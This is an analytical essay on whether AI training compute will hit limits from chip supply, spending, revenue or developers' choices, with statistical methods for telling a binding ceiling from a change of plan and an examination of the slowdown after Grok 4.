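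| Share at the start | Fixed length, supply grows 2.5× | Fixed length, supply grows 3× | Longer runs, supply grows 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 years | 9.0 years | 12.9 years |
| 2.5% | 5.3 years | 7.2 years | 10.3 years |
| 5% | 4.3 years | 5.9 years | 8.4 years |

The limits on time and chips are therefore connected. The supply of chips is a distant limit while training runs are getting longer, but it becomes about twice as close once their length stops increasing.

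The 2.5-fold figure is Epoch AI's estimate of growth since 2024 in the computing power added each quarter. In 2023, growth was roughly sixfold. It may have slowed further since, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may have been between two generations of Nvidia chips. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, reaching the equivalent of two million H100s.

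A run can use the whole installed stock of chips, including those sold in earlier years. If sales grow steadily at 2.5-fold a year, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, and 60% of it is less than a year old. A run that occupies 5% of the stock therefore occupies 8.3% of the past year's sales. Using 8.3% instead of 5% in the formula would wrongly bring the date forward by about nine months. After a surge in sales like that of 2023, the stock grows faster than sales for a while. In 2025 the stock tripled while the capacity added grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

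Some of the chips sold are not yet running because they take time to install. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

### How much each developer has

A developer will run out of its own chips long before it uses up the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much computing power five developers rented or used at the end of 2025. The last column of the table divides the central estimates by 16 million.

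| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of chips in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

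Together they had 38% of the chips in operation, or about half if chips take two quarters to install. The rest serve other AI companies, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and scientific models.

If OpenAI had done a training run that used 2.5% of the world's chips, the run would have occupied nearly a quarter of OpenAI's own. If OpenAI's share of world supply then stayed at 11% and its runs grew fivefold a year, they would need all of its chips in just over two years. But OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If that growth continued, its runs would take 6.6 years to need all of its chips.

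OpenAI can keep up that pace only by taking chips from others. In Epoch's illustration, the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Anthropic has already agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2.

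### Experiments and customers

Denain and Wu used data from three companies to find that final training runs take a minority of research computing. The OpenAI figures are for 2024. The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock-market listing filings and cover late 2024 to mid- or late 2025.

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
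| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what worked for others. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models. Without those models, its share would be at least 12.2%, close to the other two.

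These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often. If chips achieved 40% utilisation in final runs and 20% in experiments, final runs that received a tenth of the spending would perform 18% of the operations.

OpenAI could in principle have made its final training runs in 2024 ten times larger by cancelling all other research. This would have been a one-time increase, equal to about 17 months of growth at fivefold a year. It would also have ended the experiments that produce better methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given result faster than chips get cheaper.

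Training and serving users compete for the same chips. About half of OpenAI's computing power went to serving users in 2025, a higher share than in 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that if all of the world's newest Nvidia chips ran one large open model, Kimi K2.6, they could produce between 500 million tokens per second for very long requests and 20 billion for short ones. It put potential demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, if demand started at 4 billion and supply at 20 billion, demand would catch up in about 18 months.

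Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. The demand figures come from proxies, such as the tokens Google processes and usage by engineers at Apple and Meta, and they mix small models with large ones. Supply may also grow faster than estimated in May. In November, Epoch reported that capacity for agents, which work through long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

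Developers have been rationing chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers reach their usage limits faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora as use of its programming assistant surged. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. When chips are this scarce, a longer training run costs a developer the income it could have earned by using those chips to serve customers.

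### The case for a slowdown around 2028

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that growth in spending, which accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, must end within a few years unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. A system for training the largest models, with 100,000 H100s, cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and the one OpenAI planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, would cost $22–28 billion, an increase of about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he considers implausible.

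Once spending stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov calculates that the computing power of training systems would increase about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Another such increase at constant spending would take until about 2050.

Readers of the post raised two objections to the size of the slowdown. One was that Nvidia earns a large margin on its chips, so prices could fall sharply if demand weakened. Nesov replied that removing this margin would cut a system's cost only once, by at most 60%, which is worth 2.8 of the 22 years. Another reader used supply to estimate growth of 1.56-fold a year, with chip production rising 1.3-fold and chips improving 1.2-fold. At that rate, growth on a logarithmic scale would be 2.8 times slower than before, instead of 3.7 times. The slowdown is severe under either estimate, and the disagreement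 is mostly about whether factories keep expanding after investment levels off.

The argument depends on the condition about commercial success. Nesov wrote in 2025, when Anthropic's revenue for the whole year came to $4.6 billion.

### Revenue and spending in 2026

Revenue has since grown faster than almost anyone expected. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then went from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The total is slightly inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

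Growth appears to be slowing in newer figures. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% from the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, after more than doubling the quarter before. It also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that a main cause was $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which cost far more than long contracts. The loss is therefore partly a sign of strong demand for scarce chips. OpenAI's position looks weaker. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue in the second quarter, and that it cut prices on two models after business customers moved tasks to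 cheaper Chinese ones.

Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computation in the third quarter, or 59% of its revenue. It has also committed to pay $895 billion through 2045, nearly all of it for computing. Spread evenly, that would be about $47 billion a year, not much more than the current annual rate of $40 billion. However, the filing's total does not show how much is due in the next few years.

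The companies that build most of the data centres have less room to increase spending than the growth in AI revenue suggests. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow grew 23%. On those trends, spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it had already done so by the second quarter. Analysts have still raised their forecasts of 2026 AI capital spending, from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

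All five companies remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its life. But if both trends continued for two years after spending overtook cash from operations, spending would be 1.9 times that cash. The companies would then have to borrow or raise from shareholders nearly as much as the cash their operations bring in.

So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for infrastructure that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for Google chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

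The terms of the loans make that conclusion less reassuring for later years. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%. Lenders were thus relying largely on a supplier's credit. A single system of the kind Nesov expects in 2028 would cost almost three times this whole financing.

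### The revenue that larger runs would need

A developer does not have to recover the whole cost of a system from one run, because it can use the chips for other work afterwards. Spread over four years, a $140 billion system costs about $2.9 billion a month before electricity, so a seven-month run would cost about $20 billion. That is close to the roughly $21 billion that the largest run would cost in 2028 if training costs followed their trend of growing 3.5-fold a year, starting from the $500 million of Grok 4. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $260 billion in 2030.

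The next table compares these costs with the revenue of a developer that, like Anthropic, was earning $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. The growth rates are assumptions.

| Revenue growth per year | Revenue in 2028 | Largest run as a share | Revenue in 2030 | Largest run as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | $150 billion | 14% | $340 billion | 76% |
| 2× | $270 billion | 8% | $1.1 trillion | 24% |
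| 3× | $610 billion | 3% | $5.5 trillion | 5% |

A company in any of these rows could pay for the 2028 training run. By 2030, a company whose revenue grew slowly would have almost nothing left for staff, experiments and serving customers, while threefold growth would require a single company's revenue to equal about a twentieth of the present world economy. On these numbers, a company with Anthropic's revenue would come under spending pressure closer to 2030 than to 2028. The pressure would come sooner for a developer with less revenue, or if data-centre builders could no longer raise outside money.

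Whether revenue can keep doubling depends on what caused the growth in 2026. You and Bye suggest that programming agents may have become useful enough in late 2025 to set off a single wave of adoption. When ChatGPT set off a similar wave, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. If each improvement in the models brings in new kinds of customers, growth can continue for as long as the models improve. If the same customers are merely finishing their adoption of one product, growth will slow whatever developers train next. Sales outside programming in 2027 would help distinguish between these explanations, as would the interest rates lenders demand on loans that no supplier guarantees.

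## Telling a limit from a change of plan in the data

The largest training runs could stop growing fivefold a year because money, power or chips ran short, because developers chose smaller runs, or because several projects went badly in the same year. For the first year or two, the compute figures would look much the same in all three cases, so identifying the cause would require other evidence.

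### Growth towards a ceiling

The standard model of growth that runs into a limit is the logistic curve, which the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed for human populations in 1838. In this model

growth rate = r(1 − C/K)

Here C is the size of the largest run, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. Fivefold growth a year gives r = ln 5, or about 1.61. The bracket is the share of the ceiling still unused, and the growth rate falls in proportion to that share.

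| Size of the run as a share of the ceiling | Growth per year at that moment | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9× | 1.5 years before reaching 10% |
| 10% | 4.3× | – |
| 25% | 3.3× | 0.7 years after |
| 50% | 2.2× | 1.4 years after |
| 75% | 1.5× | 2.0 years after |
| 90% | 1.2× | 2.7 years after |

At 10% of the ceiling, the exponential growth rate is still 90% of its early value, or 4.3-fold a year. This lies inside Epoch AI's interval of fourfold to sixfold for the top five language models, so the slowdown would go unnoticed. The run reaches half the ceiling only 1.4 years later, because the ratio of used to unused room, C/(K − C), grows fivefold every year and only has to rise from 1/9 to 1 (ln 9 / ln 5 = 1.4).

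Suppose the ceiling were fixed at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size Epoch thought feasible for 2030, and the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026. Growth would still be within 1% of its early rate. The largest run would reach a tenth of the ceiling in the summer of 2028 and half at the end of 2029.

A real ceiling might come with even less warning than the logistic curve, which bends gradually. A developer that keeps multiplying the size of its runs by five until it has no more chips would follow a straight line on the logarithmic chart right up to the limit.

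### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Let E be the size that a run would have reached without any ceiling. A logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling is then approximately

C = E / (1 + E/K)

A training run that would otherwise use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be 5% smaller under a ceiling of 10²⁸ FLOP and 0.05% smaller under a ceiling of 10³⁰ FLOP. Even Epoch's "confident" estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, and a ceiling shrinks a run by that much only when the run has reached two thirds of the ceiling.

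Three readings at equal intervals are enough to calculate K, which shows how sensitive the answer is to errors. If the readings are a, b and c, then

K = b(ab + bc − 2ac) / (b² − ac)

If the readings grow by exactly the same factor each time, b² equals ac, the denominator is zero, and there is no finite ceiling. The table shows what different third readings would imply about the ceiling if the first two yearly readings were 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

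| Third reading | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁶ | None (growth is speeding up) |
| 2.5 × 10²⁶ | None |
| 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 6.5 × 10²⁶ |

An error of 20% in one reading can move the estimated ceiling, K, from infinity to about three times the size of the current run. Many published estimates are off by far more. More readings would help, but early ones contain almost no information about K, however many there are.

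Population forecasts show the same problem with much better data. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University fitted a logistic curve to the 13 American censuses from 1790 to 1910. The fit was excellent and gave a ceiling of 197 million people. The forecasts were also good for a while. The curve gave 149 million for 1950, and the census counted 151 million. But the population passed the supposed ceiling in the late 1960s and reached about 330 million in 2020. The forecast failed even though the data extended well past the early part of the fitted curve, with the 1910 population already at 47% of the ceiling.

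Their curve also assumed a fixed ceiling. Most ceilings on training runs rise as companies build more factories and data centres, so even a perfect estimate of today's K would soon be out of date.

### How a ceiling distorts tests for direction

Frequent attempts to grow against a fixed ceiling can look like stasis in the data. Suppose a developer tries to triple its training compute 90% of the time and otherwise cuts it to a third, but its runs are already at the ceiling. Attempts to grow then change nothing, and after each cut the size soon returns to the ceiling. Over 100 runs, it rarely falls more than two steps below. Bookstein's R, which compares the largest distance from the start with what chance would produce, is usually between 0.2 and 0.5, below the 0.62 cut-off for stasis. A sign test shows no direction either, because rises and falls are about equally common.

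Comparing ancestors with descendants can also give the wrong answer, because models far below the ceiling have larger successors while those at the ceiling do not, a pattern that palaeontologists usually take as a sign of a passive trend. The skewness of the size distribution can help here. It is negative when a push against an upper limit crowds models together just below it and leaves a tail of small ones, and positive when models spread from a lower bound. One can also look at developers whose runs are still far below the ceiling, since they can still choose whether to make them larger.

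When the ceiling itself rises steadily, the runs below it do too. If the ceiling grows at a rate g, slower than the rate r that developers would choose, the logistic model settles at

C/K = 1 − g/r

If the ceiling rises 2.5-fold a year, developers who want fivefold annual growth end up with runs at 43% of the ceiling, and those who want tenfold growth end up at 60%. In both cases the runs grow 2.5-fold a year, so the growth rate no longer shows how much growth developers want.

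A change in the ceiling's own growth would be more revealing, because if a ceiling sets the size of the largest runs, their growth should speed up or slow down with it. Growth in chip sales slowed sharply after 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the world's chip supply had been limiting the largest runs, their growth should have slowed soon afterwards. Growth in the largest known runs did slow after February 2025, but those runs used only a few per cent of the world's chips, so the match in timing is weak evidence that chip supply limited them.

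### What to look for in a slowdown

The table compares the evidence one would expect from each cause.

| Evidence | A ceiling binds | Developers changed their plans | Bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of chips and power | Rises | Stays level or falls | Stays level |
| Waiting times for chips and grid connections | Get longer | Get shorter | Stay the same |
| Other developers | Stall at about the same time | Stall only if they adopt the same plan | Carry on growing |
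| Computing capacity | As much as possible goes to the largest run | Some is idle or does other work | A failed or late run used it |
| What developers say | They wanted a larger run | They give a reason for a smaller one | They report an accident or delay |
| Later runs | Grow as fast as the ceiling | Depend on what made the new plan attractive | Return to the earlier line |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. Prices can rise because customers are using AI more, even if no developer wants a larger training run. Idle chips may suggest a change of plan, but they may also lack electricity, in which case power is the limit. A site counts as spare capacity only if it is ready for a large run.

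A simultaneous stall across developers is strong evidence against independent bad luck. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of a setback in a given year, all five will have one in the same year only about once in 3,000 years. But the stall need not come from a physical limit, because a cheaper training method can spread through the industry within months and could lead developers to change their plans at about the same time.

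After bad luck, training runs return to the earlier trend line only if the effects are temporary. In a random walk with drift, a setback lasts, so growth returns to its earlier rate but the runs stay below the earlier line. We need several later runs to distinguish this from a ceiling that rises more slowly than the earlier trend.

Scarce chips can also cause a change of plan. When chips are expensive, a developer may decide that serving customers is a better use of them than a larger run. It could still do the larger run, but it might have chosen differently with twice as many chips. Comparing the growth of a developer's runs with the growth of its capacity helps show whether the shortage drove the decision. If capacity doubles and the largest run doesn't grow, the earlier shortage probably wasn't the main reason.

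### The slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI found in 2024 that the ten largest models at any time had grown more slowly since about 2018, at 4.2-fold a year. To check this, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán fitted both a straight line and a bent line to the data. They compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters as Akaike's does, but more heavily in all but very small samples. When they left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the bent line scored better by 21 points, and a difference of 10 counts as very strong evidence. The bent line also scored better in all 1,000 resampled datasets.

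Those numbers are less certain than they look. The date of the bend could be anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019. A line with a sudden jump in August 2018 fits almost as well as a bend, and it gives growth of 4.8-fold a year afterwards, with an interval from 3.8 to 6.0. The resampling also treats models as independent. In a random walk, shocks persist, so a search for the best place to put a bend will often find one that has no particular cause. In 2023, Andrew Lohn found a similar slowdown, but he used Epoch's data, so his result is not a separate confirmation.

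Sevilla and Roldán suggest that developers had been working through a "compute overhang". Early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so developers could scale up quickly once they saw that it worked. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to get. Sevilla and Roldán say they are not confident in this explanation.

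The overhang explanation assumes a limit on compute, but that limit would have to be rising. A fixed limit would have brought growth close to zero, but the largest runs kept growing about fourfold a year until at least May 2024. Run length is evidence against any hard limit, fixed or rising. If a typical run lasted 100 days in 2024, the 1.53-fold annual growth in run length implies about eight days in 2018. Developers could have increased compute tenfold in 2018 on the same clusters by training for less than three months. They may have had good reasons not to, such as fast-improving methods, but those would be reasons for choosing a smaller run.

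There is little direct evidence of a change of plan either. Epoch's analysis includes no statement from a developer about slowing down, and it does not cover chip prices or waiting times. A bent line fitted to Google DeepMind's models also shows growth slowing in January 2018, to 3.5-fold a year, but Epoch kept a straight line because it predicts models left out of the fit slightly better. OpenAI's series starts only in August 2017, too late to show a bend. The data therefore cannot show whether developers slowed down together.

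Temporary bad luck is the least likely explanation, because growth never returned to its earlier trend. From 2010 to June 2020, the ten largest models grew 6.9-fold a year. If they had kept that pace from January 2018 to May 2024, instead of slowing to 4.2-fold a year, they would have ended up more than 20 times larger. A gradual end to easy growth fits the evidence best, with developers' budgets and the clusters they could build both contributing. It is unknown how much of the slowdown was a limit and how much was a choice.

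### The record since Grok 4

Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run fourteen months after its release in July 2025. Fivefold annual growth would have raised the record 6.5-fold by then. Taken at face value, the listing means that the largest runs had stopped growing.

A newer estimate puts the training of GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 50 million times the total for GPT-1 in 2018 and almost twice that of Grok 4. The New York Times published this figure in October 2026 along with those for earlier GPT models, and Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives them in Italian. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the underlying estimates to Epoch AI.

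The public information about Astra's hardware agrees with this figure. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that training took 90 to 120 days. At the 16-bit chip speed assumed earlier and 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips would perform between 7.8 × 10²⁶ and 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. Whoever made the estimate may have started from the same number of chips and a similar running time, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Training at 8-bit precision could have doubled the total.

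On this estimate, the record grew about 1.7-fold a year after Grok 4. Chance could plausibly explain growth this slow. The earlier tests assumed a typical deviation of 0.4 orders of magnitude per half-year. With that deviation, a random walk that grows fivefold a year on average rises by less than a factor of two over 14 months about 19% of the time. If the deviation is only 0.2, the probability drops to about 4%.

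#### Missing figures

Some of the apparent stall came from missing data. Epoch's method of estimating compute from test scores does not work for reasoning models, and by 2026 most leading models were reasoning models. The record would therefore have looked flat even if the largest runs had continued on the old trend. Anthropic's and Google's largest 2026 models may have exceeded Grok 4's total compute, but neither company publishes the figures needed to check.

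Counting models has the same weakness. Epoch AI projected from past trends that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Its counts include only models with a compute estimate, so a shortfall could mean fewer large runs or more secrecy.

OpenAI has since released a series of loss figures that does not depend on outside estimates. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of its models after pretraining, measured on text they had not seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

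If OpenAI had been releasing models with ever larger pretraining runs throughout 2025 and keeping their size secret, the loss should have fallen. It did not, so the pause in OpenAI's pretraining growth was probably real. But OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that the test set is small.

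The loss cannot be converted into a compute figure either. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compute rose about eightfold and the loss fell by 0.08. At that rate, a fall from 0.91 to 0.8 would take about 18 times GPT-4's compute, while the estimate for Astra is almost 50 times. Diminishing returns would raise the figure of 18, and better methods would lower it. A falling loss is therefore some evidence that training runs got larger, but a flat loss is stronger evidence that they did not.

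#### The move to reinforcement learning

The flat stretch coincided with the shift to reinforcement learning that made GPT-5's final training run smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI still used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, counting experiments. Capacity thus went to other work, as one would expect from a change of plan.

Like Epoch, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, expected in 2025 that the decrease would be temporary. Transformer quotes him as saying that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". The loss figures from GPT-5.3 onwards and the size of Astra both fit his prediction, but they also fit a temporary chip shortage that ended when new data centres opened.

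#### The cost of tying up chips

Josh You of Epoch AI thought the shortage was part of the explanation. He told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. The run would probably have used around half of the company's chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, OpenAI used 44% of its computing power to serve customers. That leaves 280,000 chips for research, so even a run on 200,000 chips would have taken more than 70% of them.

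You's minimum is plausible. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 320,000 chips, or about 160,000 at 8-bit precision. OpenAI could have done the run, but it would have had to give up most of its experiments for those 90 days.

Few companies had enough chips in one place, either. Epoch AI puts the largest data centre at 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 and 300,000 in June. Developers without such a site would have had to train across several, which is less efficient.

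That limit rose quickly. At the rate Lee calculated for December 2025, the largest site could do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. By November 2026, the largest site had five times the computing power of the largest in June 2025. Yet the largest known training run less than doubled between Grok 4 and Astra. World chip supply was not the obstacle either, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used little more than a tenth of it.

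If there had been a hard ceiling, the largest runs would have grown along with the largest sites, so a ceiling is a poor explanation for the whole period, though it may have mattered for individual developers in early 2025. The record rose again in 2026 even though chips were scarce. Rental prices rose early that year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes demand as still outstripping supply in November. Because of the scarcity, developers had to give up experiments and sales to do a large run, but they could still do one.

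The evidence suggests that OpenAI deliberately shifted towards reasoning and experiments, a change that the scarcity of chips made more attractive. Missing figures made the slowdown look like a standstill across the industry. It is unknown whether Google and Anthropic slowed down at the same time, so developers cannot be compared, which would be one of the better tests for a common limit.

You expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. Astra is not clear evidence against his forecast, because the estimate of its training compute is slightly below that and covers all of its training, including reinforcement learning.

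OpenAI's next large run could be a better test. Nvidia expects it to use 400,000 chips, which Infobae says could fill the whole Stargate site in Texas. If OpenAI trained on all of them for as long as it trained Astra, the run would take about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size by September 2027 would be fourfold growth in a year, close to the old pace, but still well below the 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP that the old trend implies for that date. If the chips were running and OpenAI again used only 100,000 of them for its largest run, a hardware shortage would be an unlikely explanation.
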